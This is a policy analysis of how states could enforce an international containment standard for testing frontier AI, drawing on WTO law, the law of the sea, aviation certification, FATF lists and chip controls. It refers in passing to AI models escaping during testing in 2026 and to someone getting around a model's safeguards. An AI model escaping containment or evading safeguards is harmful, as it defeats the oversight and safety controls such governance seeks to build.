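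In 2012 the Codex Alimentarius Commission voted by secret ballot, at the EU's request, on residue limits for ractopamine, a drug that keeps pigs lean. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) records that delegates agreed to the secret ballot by 92 votes to 41, agreed to vote on the limits by 68 to 64, and adopted them by 69 to 67. Seven delegations abstained, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*. If one delegation had changed sides, the vote would have been a tie. The US was on the winning side but still thought voting should be a rare exception to consensus. Codex voted again in 2023 to adopt limits for zilpaterol, another growth promoter, according to Food Law News' *Maximum residue limits for zilpaterol adopted by Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2023).

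Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* pointed out that the ractopamine limit made it easier for exporters to challenge countries with stricter rules. But eFeedLink's *EU against international limit on ractopamine* (2012) quoted a European Commission spokesman saying the EU intended to keep its import ban, and no government appears to have brought a WTO case against the ban. *Ractopamine* (2012), an EU Council paper, stressed how small the majority for the limit had been.

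Taiwan, which belongs to the WTO but not to Codex, reacted differently. Within a month of the vote, its legislature agreed to allow beef containing small amounts of the drug. The US had been pressing Taiwan on this for years, so the standard was at most part of the reason. But it gave Taiwan's government an international limit to point to, which is roughly what an AI body would hope to offer a reluctant state.

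Under the sardine ruling, the containment standard could still benefit from Article 2.4 if an AI council adopted it by ten votes to five, without consensus. The five members that voted against it might resent facing trade complaints over it, which is a good reason to require two-thirds of the council rather than the simple majority that was enough in Codex.

### Which bodies count as international

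Ten years after the sardine case, the Appellate Body became more demanding about what counts as an international standardising body. The US allowed sellers to label tuna "dolphin-safe" only under conditions that much of Mexico's tuna could not meet. Mexico argued that the US should have used the standard of a regional dolphin-protection agreement. In *US-Tuna II* (2012), the Appellate Body rejected this argument because an international standardising body must be open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members, and new countries could join the agreement only by invitation.

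*Tuna* (2012), a post on a trade law blog, notes that under the ruling the standard-setter can be any "body", even one that mainly does other work and has adopted only one standard. But WTO members must recognise the body's standard-setting, and the judges also consider whether it deserves that recognition. They look at principles that a WTO committee agreed in 2000, which include transparency, openness, impartiality and attention to the concerns of developing countries.

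Those principles also include consensus, which is in tension with the sardine ruling. Under the committee's text, standards bodies should have procedures for seeking consensus and trying to reconcile conflicting views, so a vote after a serious attempt at agreement is probably acceptable. No WTO tribunal seems to have ruled on this for a standard adopted by as narrow a vote as the ractopamine limits.

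The hypothetical AI body would have a good claim to be international if any WTO member could join on the same terms, but not if it were a group of rich democracies that admitted others by invitation, even with excellent engineers. Open membership would also let governments that want a weak standard join and vote for one. The council should let every member comment on drafts, because only 15 of the 60 members would have seats and the committee's principles include openness at each stage.

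Another difficulty is that the TBT Agreement defines a standard as a document with which compliance is not mandatory. A containment standard that binds 60 governments may not fit that definition. The body could reply that the standard does not bind developers until a national law requires them to comply. It would be safer to publish the same text separately as a voluntary specification for developers, and have trade law refer to that version.

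### The same method at sea

The law of the sea uses a stronger kind of reference because it requires states to legislate. Under Article 211 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a state must pass pollution laws for the ships that fly its flag. These laws must have at least the same effect as "generally accepted international rules and standards", which mostly come from the International Maritime Organization (IMO). Article 94 imposes a similar duty on safety. These duties change as the IMO's rules change and gain acceptance. About 170 parties have joined the convention, including China but not the US.

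The convention also has its own courts, which most IMO treaties lack. In *The Law of the Sea and the International Regulation of Shipping*, Heidar (2026) cites a 2014 judgment by the tribunal he presides over. The tribunal held that a state must exercise effective control over the ships it registers so that they comply with generally accepted international regulations.

Lawyers disagree about whether this covers rules that a state never ratified. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, thought the convention's parties would have to comply with all widely recognised standards. For example, they expected Annex V of MARPOL, which covers ships' garbage, to apply even to states that had not accepted it. *The "Other" Law of the Sea* describes a different argument, that states follow some shipping treaties so widely that the rules have become custom and apply to every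 state that has not expressly opted out.

The best reply is that MARPOL lets a state join without accepting Annex V, a choice that would mean little if another treaty imposed the annex anyway. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty also cannot bind a state outside it without that state's consent. Supporters answer that the state consented when it joined the law of the sea convention. They can add that if "generally accepted" covered only custom and treaties the state had ratified, the phrase would add almost nothing to its existing duties.

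The supporters seem right about detailed rules that nearly all shipping already follows, but less right about a new rule with few parties. The 2014 judgment did not settle the question, since that part of the case concerned whether Guinea-Bissau could disregard a ship's registration in Panama.

If the US and China, the main hosts, rejected the containment standard, it would be hard to call it "generally accepted". An AI treaty that borrowed that phrase could avoid years of argument by defining it, for instance as any standard that has been in force for at least 60 states for a year.

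### Is an AI model a product?

The TBT Agreement covers goods, while services come under a separate WTO agreement, the GATS, which gives international standards much less weight. Most customers use a frontier model over the internet without receiving a copy, which looks like a service. WTO judges have already applied the GATS to online gambling, so it can cover services delivered remotely. Downloaded model weights are harder to classify, because governments have disagreed since the 1990s about whether software that crosses a border electronically is a good.

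| What crosses the border | Agreement most likely to apply | Weight of the containment standard |
|---|---|---|
| A robot or car with a model inside | TBT | Regulators must use it as a basis if it is relevant to their product rule |
| Model weights on a physical drive | Probably TBT | The same |
| Downloaded model weights | Disputed | Depends on the classification |
| Access to a model over the internet | GATS | Judges may take it into account where the state has opened that service to foreign firms |
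| Nothing, because the model is still under test | Neither | None |

Even for a robot, the containment standard may not count as a product rule. The TBT Agreement covers product characteristics and "related" production methods. A model tested on an isolated machine may be identical to one tested on a connected machine, just as tuna can be the same whether or not dolphins were harmed in catching it. Trade lawyers dispute whether the agreement covers methods that leave no trace in the product. In a 2014 case about seal fur, the Appellate Body left open which production methods count.

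Labels are an exception. The agreement covered the dolphin-safe label even though that label concerned fishing methods, so it would probably also cover a compulsory label reading "tested in isolation". But a label would come too late to prevent an escape during testing. The duty to report a breach within 72 hours has even less to do with a product.

The TBT route therefore looks promising for safety features in AI-equipped goods, but not for containment. If an AI body wrote a standard for emergency shutdown switches in robots, Article 2.4 would fit it well.

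### Could a state ban non-compliant AI?

Suppose State A bans models whose developers did not isolate their dangerous tests, and State B, also a WTO member, complains that the ban shuts out its largest company. State A should expect to need an exception under trade law, even if it argues that it treats every developer alike, because trade judges have often compared products without regard to how firms made them.

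The WTO's agreements on goods and on services both allow a state to take measures necessary to protect human life or health, provided it does not use them to discriminate arbitrarily or as a disguised restriction on trade. State A could point to the escapes of 2026 as evidence of danger. State B's best answer is that refusing to buy a model does not make the test in State B any safer. State A would then have to show that losing access to State A's market gives the developer a real reason to change how it tests.

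A dispute over shrimp suggests how State A should write its ban. The US had refused shrimp from countries that did not require fishing boats to protect sea turtles. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted that such a ban could be lawful, even though it depended on how fleets caught the shrimp. It ruled against the US for requiring other countries to use essentially its own methods and for negotiating seriously with some countries but not others. The US made its rules more flexible and won in 2001. State A should accept other methods that isolate a test equally well, offer State B talks before the ban starts, and apply the ban to its allies' developers as well.

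State A could also invoke national security. The preamble to the TBT Agreement recognises that no country should be prevented from protecting its essential security. The WTO agreements on goods and on services let a member take action it "considers necessary" for that purpose during a war or "other emergency in international relations". The US maintains that each government decides for itself whether this exception applies. WTO panels have disagreed since 2019, and they look for something like armed conflict or a serious crisis between states. Sloppy testing at a foreign company probably wouldn't qualify, but an attack that used an escaped model might.

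The security exception would be the easiest to abuse. A government wanting to protect its own AI industry could call every foreign model a threat, and other countries would copy it. The health exception requires more evidence, so it is the better choice for a body that wants people to take its standard seriously.

### Enforcement without an Appellate Body

The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the US blocked the appointment of new judges. WTO panels still issue rulings, but the losing country can stop a ruling from becoming binding by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members.

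More than 50 WTO members, including the EU and China, have joined a substitute appeal system based on arbitration. A dispute between those two over an AI standard could therefore still end in a binding decision. The US has not joined, so it could block an adverse ruling by appealing.

Enforcement was weak against powerful countries even when the system worked. Antigua and Barbuda won its case against US restrictions on online gambling in 2005, but the US did not change its law to comply. In 2007 arbitrators allowed Antigua to retaliate by suspending up to $21 million a year in protections for American intellectual property, a trivial amount for the US. A small country that challenged a major AI host could expect a similar result.

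A standard can influence governments even if no court enforces it. Officials often write rules to avoid trade disputes, and those with few AI experts would welcome a text they could copy and defend. A standard helps most in countries that already want to regulate.

### Trade law does not make a state regulate

State B can comply fully with the TBT Agreement without having any law on AI testing. Article 2.4 applies to technical regulations that a member has or is writing, but does not require a member to write one. If State B's developer runs dangerous tests on a connected machine and no law forbids it, other members have nothing to challenge under the agreement.

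Exporters also have little reason to complain that State B is too relaxed about its own labs. Governments usually bring trade cases when their exporters lose sales, and exporters lose sales when foreign rules are too strict.

Referring to a standard in trade law could even discourage a cautious government from setting stricter rules. Suppose the standard for AI-equipped cars accepted software barriers during testing, while State A required developers to physically disconnect the machines. If the TBT Agreement covered State A's rule, an exporter's government could argue that State A should have used the international standard. The exporter's government would have to prove that software barriers were adequate for State A's aims, which would give State A a decent defence, but State A's trade ministry might still prefer to weaken the rule to avoid a dispute. The AI body should therefore state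 in each standard that it is a minimum and that stricter national rules are consistent with it. This statement would not bind WTO judges, but it would make it harder to win a claim that a stricter rule contradicts the standard.

The law of the sea has better wording, since it requires states to have laws that meet the international rule as a minimum. Governments could put a similar duty into new digital trade agreements. The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020, asks its members to "endeavour" to consider internationally recognised principles when they write AI governance frameworks. A stronger clause would require each member to pass testing laws at least as effective as the containment standard. State B would still have to agree, but it might do so if the trade deal gave its companies something in return.

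## Making access to markets and chips depend on compliance

State B's largest developer needs customers, data centres and chips, some of which other countries control. The 60 members could adopt conditional market access, a rule that lets only compliant firms, or firms from certified states, sell in their markets. Trade law does not make State B regulate AI tests, but this rule would give the developer a reason to isolate its tests even if State B never told it to.

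Governments have for decades made access depend on compliance for shipowners, airlines, chemical producers and banks. This pressure works best when the outsider badly needs access and the members can manage without the outsider. For frontier AI the second condition is doubtful, because the members' own companies and hospitals use the models their governments would threaten to block.

### Ports that treat every flag alike

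MARPOL, the ship-pollution treaty, binds only its parties, but Article 5(4) requires them to give ships from non-party states "no more favourable treatment" than their own. Such a ship must therefore meet the treaty's rules whenever it enters a party's port. This respects the rule that treaties bind only states that consent to them, because the ship's home government acquires no new duty and the shipowner chooses to enter the port.

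Inspectors normally start with a ship's certificates. A ship from a country outside the treaty has none under it, so they have to inspect the ship itself more closely. If they find serious defects, they can detain the ship until the owner fixes them, and the owner loses money every day it sits idle. European countries have coordinated their inspections since 1982 under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, and a ship they detain repeatedly can lose access to every port in the group.

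The pressure fails when a shipowner can find enough business elsewhere. Many old tankers that carry sanctioned oil avoid strict ports and trade with countries that make few checks. An AI regulator would also learn less from inspection at the border. An inspector can see a cracked hull, but to learn how a developer tested a model, the importing country would need evidence from the lab or from a home regulator it trusted.

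### Ranking the regulator, not the airline

Article 33 of the Chicago Convention requires members to recognise each other's certificates for aircraft and crews if the issuing state's requirements meet or exceed ICAO's minimum standards. If a state falls below that minimum, other countries can refuse entry to its airlines.

Since 1992 the FAA, the US aviation regulator, has used this condition to rank foreign regulators. Airlines from a Category 1 country can add flights to the US. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights, under closer inspection, but cannot start new ones or carry passengers under a US partner's flight code.

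The FAA downgraded Mexico to Category 2 on 25 May 2021. As travel recovered from the pandemic, US airlines could add flights to Mexico, but Mexican airlines could not add flights to the US. Delta had to stop selling seats under its own code on flights that its partner Aeroméxico operated. After Mexico changed its aviation law and strengthened its regulator, the FAA restored the country's ranking on 14 September 2023.

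The FAA was judging Mexico's regulator and had not accused Aeroméxico of flying unsafely. That seems unfair to the airline, but it gave a large company a strong reason to press its government for better inspectors. An international AI body could create the same pressure by certifying jurisdictions rather than individual firms. Jurisdictional certification would be a finding, based on audits of a state's regulator, that the state's regulation and enforcement meet the standard.

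The EU's air safety list, which dates from 2006, is more flexible. The EU can ban one airline or every airline that a weak regulator oversees, and it can readmit a good airline before the rest. In 2009 it let Indonesia's Garuda return while most other Indonesian airlines stayed banned. An AI body should copy this flexibility. If State B's regulator could not qualify, State B's developer could still qualify alone by inviting the body's auditors into its labs, unless State B forbade it.

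### The ozone treaty's trade limits

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol required members to stop importing listed chemicals from countries outside the treaty from 1990. Later, members also had to stop exporting the chemicals to those countries and importing products from them that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out risked losing both suppliers and customers. But members could still trade with an outsider if they found, from data it supplied, that it complied fully. An AI treaty should offer State B the same exemption, since the aim is to get the tests isolated, whether or not State B signs.

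The threat was strong from the start because the protocol could take effect only once countries with at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption had ratified it, so the members were always the larger market. Every UN member state eventually joined, though aid and affordable substitutes were also part of the reason.

Members considered restricting goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a solvent, but decided in 1993 that enforcing such a limit was not feasible. An AI coalition would face the same difficulty with software written with help from a non-compliant model.

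### The money-laundering lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) publishes two lists of countries with weak controls on dirty money. A country on the grey list has promised to fix its weaknesses by agreed dates and accepts closer monitoring until then, according to FATF (2026). FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) shows 22 jurisdictions on the grey list in June. On 30 October FATF removed four and added none. The blacklist contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, and FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against the first two, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026).

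Grey-listing does its damage mostly through banks' own caution. It does not by itself forbid any payment, and National Law Review points out that it does not even require US banks to run extra checks on every customer with a link to the country, because banks' duties come from domestic law. But many banks use automated systems to rate countries by risk, and update the ratings when FATF publishes its lists. Some then demand more paperwork, and others drop their customers there because checking them costs more than the business is worth.

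FATF put Côte d'Ivoire on the grey list on 25 October 2024 and took it off on 30 October 2026. In those two years the country tightened its supervision of banks, made it easier to find out who owns companies, and investigated and prosecuted more money laundering, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026). Firms in a listed country can expect slower payments and higher costs. Leaving the list does not guarantee cheaper loans or more investment.

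*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), a staff paper from the International Monetary Fund, gives the best-known estimate of what listing costs. It found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of quarterly GDP. A country that produces $100 billion a year would therefore receive about $1.9 billion less per quarter around the time of listing.

Countries with weak controls may lose investors even if they aren't listed, so the paper had to separate the effect of listing from that of a country's other problems. It used quarterly data for 2000 to 2017 from 81 mostly emerging and developing economies, 28 of which FATF had grey-listed. Kida and Paetzold started with 2,842 possible control variables, including interest rates, credit ratings and combinations of these. They used a statistical technique called lasso to pick the ones that best predicted capital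 flows and, separately, the ones that best predicted grey-listing. They then estimated the effect of listing with an ordinary regression that held both sets constant.

The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4.6% to 10.5% of GDP. That interval is for the average effect, and individual countries could fall well outside it. Grey-listing accounted for only 0.7% of the observations. The estimate also drops from 7.6% to 4.8% if the event is defined as one quarter on either side of the announcement instead of three.

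A newer study, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), found a much smaller effect. Using data from 86 countries, 45 of them grey-listed, it put the fall in inflows at 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million for the same $100 billion economy. Lagarda and Verastegui tried to separate the effect of the formal listing from the effect of what investors had already worked out, which explains some of the gap. They also found that inflows recovered by only 40% to 70% after a country left the list.

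Even the lower figures would worry a finance minister, though neither paper measured whether listing reduced money laundering. The findings are useful to an AI body because they show that a list can hurt a state without a treaty or a ban. Insurers, cloud companies and large corporate customers might avoid a developer from a listed state for fear of having to explain an accident.

### Who controls customers, clouds and chips

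A coalition of countries with many users of an AI company's products may have less leverage over the company than it expects. Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025) reported that nearly 80% of consumer use of Anthropic's Claude came from outside the US. But the US accounted for nearly two-thirds of the company's sales in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), which draws on a confidential filing. Subscriptions brought in only $789 million that year, while customers who paid by usage brought in about $3.8 billion.

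These figures cover one developer in one year. Anthropic's revenue has grown sharply since then, to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and the share from each country may have changed. Other developers may depend more on foreign customers.

Cloud companies are a more concentrated point of control. Amazon and Google handled 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales through their platforms, and they also rent the company much of its computing power. If they refused to carry models from non-compliant developers, those models would be unavailable on their platforms in dozens of countries. But both are American and have invested billions in Anthropic. Members could require them to follow the containment standard when selling to local customers, but could not easily control whom they serve in the United States.

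The supply of AI chips is more concentrated than that of nuclear equipment. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each of the sensitive nuclear goods that exporting countries jointly control has between six and 59, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). Belfield proposed that only countries with certified regulation of frontier AI should be able to import the most advanced chips.

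Several critical suppliers are outside the US. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory. Anthropic told investors that most advanced chip manufacturing is in Taiwan, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). In theory, a few middle-sized economies could stop the supply of new chips to every frontier developer.

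In practice, the US also has some control over this supply chain. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and the US has used the American parts in ASML's machines to extend its export rules to other countries' products. Taiwan and South Korea also rely on the US for their defence. They seem very unlikely to refuse chips to American developers over a testing standard. Belfield expected the US and its allies to run the scheme, and it would work best against countries that make no advanced chips themselves.

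Even a complete ban would take time to affect developers, because they would keep the chips they already had. Belfield also assumed that computing power would keep driving progress. If better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips, control over chips would matter less.

### Eighteen days in June

The US government used this kind of control in June 2026. Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department on 12 June, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order required an export licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and relied on a 2018 law about exports of emerging technology, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

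Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners in the US and abroad, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. The company could not reliably screen users by nationality, as Tech Policy Press explains, so the order cut off American customers too.

Anthropic complied but objected strongly. It said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed that someone had found a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that this exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that new releases by frontier developers would essentially stop if governments applied the same test to everyone. It accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this argument, and outsiders have seen too little of the government's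 evidence to judge the danger.

The pressure worked quickly. The government eased some of the limits on Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the rest on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the company agreed in return to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. The letter had gone only to Anthropic, but they report that OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 under pressure from the administration, offering it first to partners that the government had approved.

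An AI body should learn from the bluntness of the order, which had no published threshold, warning period or exception for essential users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. Better nationality checks would make it easier to target a future order narrowly, but also to use one against particular countries.

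The episode was an unwelcome reminder to other governments that Washington controls access to American models. A coalition planning to refuse those models has to consider that Washington can cut off its access first, with little warning.

### A simple test of leverage

A developer has a financial reason to comply when the profit it would lose is greater than the cost of following the standard:

Coalition's share of revenue × total revenue × profit margin > cost of compliance

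Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $60 billion and a 10% margin, for a profit of $6 billion. Isolating its tests and reporting breaches might cost $500 million a year. A stricter standard that also delayed its releases might cost $2 billion. These numbers are illustrative, but the revenue and margin are close to Anthropic's. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, according to Bloomberg figures in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

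| Coalition's share of revenue | Yearly profit at stake | Complies if it costs $500 million? | Complies if it costs $2 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $300 million | No | No |
| 10% | $600 million | Yes | No |
| 20% | $1.2 billion | Yes | No |
| 35% | $2.1 billion | Yes | Yes, barely |
| 60% | $3.6 billion | Yes | Yes |

The coalition must account for about 8% of the developer's revenue to make complying with the cheaper standard worthwhile, and about 33% for the expensive one. If the developer's sales were spread like Anthropic's in 2025, every country except the US would have to join to reach 35%. A coalition with half of those foreign sales would account for about 17%, putting roughly $1 billion of the developer's revenue at stake. That is enough to get the developer to isolate the tests, but not to delay a release.

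The amount at stake depends heavily on the choice of profit margin. A developer's average margin is low because it spends so much on research and training, and those costs hardly fall when it loses a market. If serving foreign customers costs only half of what they pay, the relevant margin is 50%, and losing a coalition that accounts for 17% of revenue would mean losing about $5 billion in profit. A developer that makes a loss overall, as Anthropic did in 2025, would therefore still care about losing customers.

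The threat is also weaker against a developer that is short of computing power, which could offset some of its loss by using the capacity it saved abroad to serve customers at home. For the threat to work, a developer also has to believe that it would get caught. If auditors had only an even chance of finding a connected test, the expected loss would halve, and a coalition with 10% of revenue could no longer secure even the cheaper standard.

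The test also leaves out what closing the market would cost the coalition. The threat is believable only if members could bear that cost. They could start with a smaller penalty, such as refusing to buy the developer's models for government use, which would hurt their own economies less than a full ban.

### What the pressure would miss

A developer can keep its strongest model inside the company and use it for research. A rule that covers only products would not apply to that model, although it might be the most dangerous one to test on a connected machine. Members should therefore make access depend on how a firm tests all its models, including those it does not plan to sell. They would have to verify this inside the lab. A company that earned enough from internal use might also decide it could do without foreign customers.

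A developer that releases its model's weights openly earns little from each copy, so the threat of losing a market counts for little in the test above. Members could order websites in their territory to remove the files and forbid banks and hospitals to build on the model. This would probably deter large organisations, which worry about lawsuits, but it would do very little to stop a criminal who already had a copy.

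Chips are small and valuable, which makes them attractive to smugglers. When the ozone treaty restricted refrigerants in the 1990s, smugglers brought large quantities into the US, and an AI chip is worth far more per kilogram. Belfield suggests giving each advanced chip a unique number, recording every sale in a registry and checking at random that the chips are where they should be. A developer could still rent computing power in a third country, so cloud companies would also have to know who their customers were and report very large training runs.

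Retaliation has defeated a rule like this before. In January 2012 the EU began requiring foreign airlines to surrender emission allowances for flights to and from Europe. China forbade its airlines to take part without permission, and the US Congress passed a law that let the transportation secretary forbid American airlines to comply. In November the EU agreed to suspend the rule for intercontinental flights. Hardly any big airline could give up flying to Europe, but the EU backed down because the dispute had become one between governments.

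The same could happen with AI. If the US made it illegal for its developers to follow the containment standard, they wouldn't follow it openly, however much of their revenue was at stake. The US could also respond with tariffs on unrelated goods, as it threatened to punish countries over the shipping charge.

FATF listing also harms poorer states. FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said in October that 84% of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries had the lowest effectiveness rating, according to ANI's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. FATF agreed to give these countries more support but kept its standards the same. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the loss of capital fell mainly on emerging and developing economies. None of the G7 countries that founded FATF appears ever to have been on its lists.

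A chip rule could repeat this pattern. A poor country with no AI regulator would fail certification and lose access to chips that its universities and hospitals need, even though it has no developer capable of causing the harm the rule is meant to prevent. An AI body should let any country import enough chips for ordinary use and require certification only for very large clusters. It could also pay for a shared regional regulator, and it should give countries time to set one up before imposing any restrictions.

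### Do the middle powers have enough leverage?

PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr's argument that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and South Africa, together with EU members, should make access to their combined markets depend on pre-release testing and independent audits. These countries could also pool their research institutes and test facilities. LaForge and Orr want them to agree on a plan before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

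The economics give some support to making market access depend on compliance. Isolating tests from the internet costs little compared with a leading developer's revenue, and doing it for one large market covers all the others, because a developer can't claim to have contained a model that it also tests online. Companies would also rather meet one shared rule than 20 national ones. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code for the most capable models, although their own government did not require it. Meta refused, which suggests that the European market gives companies a real but limited incentive to comply.

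Almost all the other evidence supports the sceptics. In the one filing available, most of the revenue comes from the US, where the main cloud companies are also based. The coalition's members have no equivalent models of their own, so a ban could hurt their economies more than it hurt the developer. Each member would also be tempted to grant an exception in return for a new data centre. India, which LaForge and Orr count among the leaders, did not sign the Finnish-Norwegian call at its launch. The threat would have little effect on Chinese developers that release their weights.

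The middle powers seem to have enough leverage for only a modest standard. They could probably get most developers to isolate dangerous tests and report breaches, as long as the US government did not forbid it. They could not force a developer to stop training a model or to delay a release for months. The US government's position matters more than any figure in the table. It rejects international control of AI but has so far let its companies sign a European code.

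The coalition would do best to begin by demanding that developers isolate their tests and report breaches. Governments would find this awkward to refuse, since few would want to defend a developer's right to hide from hospitals that a dangerous model had escaped and reached them. Members could first publish a list of developers that do not comply, then end government purchases from them after six months, and close the wider market only if a listed developer had a serious escape.

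## Testing the proposed designs against refusal by a leading AI state

The middle powers could probably get a modest standard adopted if Washington did not forbid it. Several published designs for an AI body are more ambitious, and each handles refusal by a state differently. Four refusals are useful for testing these designs: the United States stays out, China joins but files a difference on isolation, a developer moves its tests to a non-member, and a non-member's developer publishes its model's weights.

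### How each design deals with the unwilling

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed plan for reaching states that do not join. It proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states, much as the US aviation regulator ranks its foreign counterparts. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states, and could also stop exporting chips to those states.

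After some lead time, a state might have to write these trade limits into its own law to be certified. Normally a government that punishes an outsider bears the cost itself and hopes others will follow. Under this rule, a government that did not punish the outsider would lose its own certificate, so members would have to act together to avoid enforcing the standard. Only national regulators would deal directly with developers, unless a state asked the IAIO for help. This should reassure governments that fear foreign inspectors would steal their labs' secrets. The plan does not cover military AI.

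Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty "conditional" on the level of risk. Any developer training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would face audits of the model, its information security and its management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. No institute has the power to do this today. *New AI safety treaty paper out* (Barten, 2025) says these risks include humans losing control of AI.

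Supporters of an "ICAO for AI" want shared technical rules and incident reports, with national regulators handling enforcement. They would leave export controls and access to computing power to separate deals between governments. This follows the 1944 compromise on civil aviation. The US wanted open competition, while Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares, so the negotiators agreed on technical rules and left routes mostly to bilateral deals. An AI body built this way would be easier to join than the IAIO but would lack the IAIO's strongest means of pressure.

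The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) calls for a UN-centred system based on broad consensus, which would have little leverage over a state that refused to agree. Most of the report's contributors are from Chinese institutions, including companies such as Alibaba Cloud and Tencent. One of its two leaders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, also co-wrote the IAIO plan. The two documents differ on chip export controls, which the conference's report criticises as zero-sum thinking that leaves less room for cooperation.

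In Just Security's *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), Craig Martin and Michael Kelly look to game theory for reasons why the US and China, the two main home states, might cooperate. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and release frontier AI in ways that others can verify and independently audit.

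A textbook game shows why verification matters so much to a bargain like this. Suppose each government scores a quarter of mutual restraint at 3 points, a quarter in which both ignore the rules at 1, and a quarter of cheating while the other holds back at 5. Once one side discovers cheating, the deal ends for good. Restraint then pays for both sides if:

δⁿ ≥ (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5

Here δ is how much a government values the next quarter relative to this one, and n is the number of quarters before the other side notices the cheating. If the other side notices after one quarter, each government needs to value the next quarter at least half as much as the present one. If it takes a year, the figure rises to 84%. The scores are invented, but slow detection makes cheating more tempting whatever they are. Audits every four years would be far too infrequent to sustain such a deal.

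### Why FINRA can bind a broker

The last design comes from the industry. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report in The Information that the three companies plan to set up this authority by early 2027. It would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. They now plan to go ahead without federal oversight and have not said what enforcement powers the authority would have.

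Their reported model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates more than 3,000 US brokerage firms. FINRA's power comes from Congress, which requires most firms that trade securities for the public to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, and join a registered association under the Securities Exchange Act. FINRA is the only such association for ordinary brokers, so a broker it expels loses the legal right to do most of its business. The SEC approves most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties, and a broker that loses there can go to a federal court.

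FINRA is weaker where it lacks this backing. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that it could not sue to collect its fines, so a broker who leaves the industry may never pay. In 2024 another appeals court stopped it from expelling a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC reviewed the decision. The court thought a private body probably could not hold that much power without government review.

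A voluntary AI authority could still bind its members by contract. A developer might promise to isolate dangerous tests and report breaches within 72 hours, and agree to forfeit a $500 million deposit if it broke that promise. A court could enforce the contract, but it could not make a developer join, or stop one from leaving once its notice period ended. Expulsion would embarrass the developer without taking away its right to operate. If the remaining members then agreed to boycott it, they could face an antitrust lawsuit. FINRA has much more protection from such lawsuits because it acts under the SEC's supervision.

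Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, suggests that developers could jointly own an insurer that enforces standards and has members review each other's incidents. Since every member would help pay for any member's disaster, each would have a reason to check on the rest. US nuclear plants also have a mutual insurer, but federal rules require them to carry insurance, whereas an AI developer that disliked the terms could go without it.

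Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US telecoms regulator, argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* for ensuring that labs' decisions serve the public interest. The worry is fair, because three companies that write the rules for their own tests will be tempted to write rules they already pass. Congress could solve much of this problem by requiring frontier developers to join an authority supervised by a federal agency, which would make the authority resemble FINRA in law as well as in name.

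### The four refusals

The table assumes that the IAIO, the conditional treaty and the ICAO for AI each have 60 members and have adopted the containment standard. The US is not a member in the first column but is in the second. Martin and Kelly's plan appears as a bargain between the US and China.

| Design | The US refuses to join | China files a difference on isolation | A developer moves tests to a non-member | A non-member's developer releases weights |
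|---|---|---|---|---|
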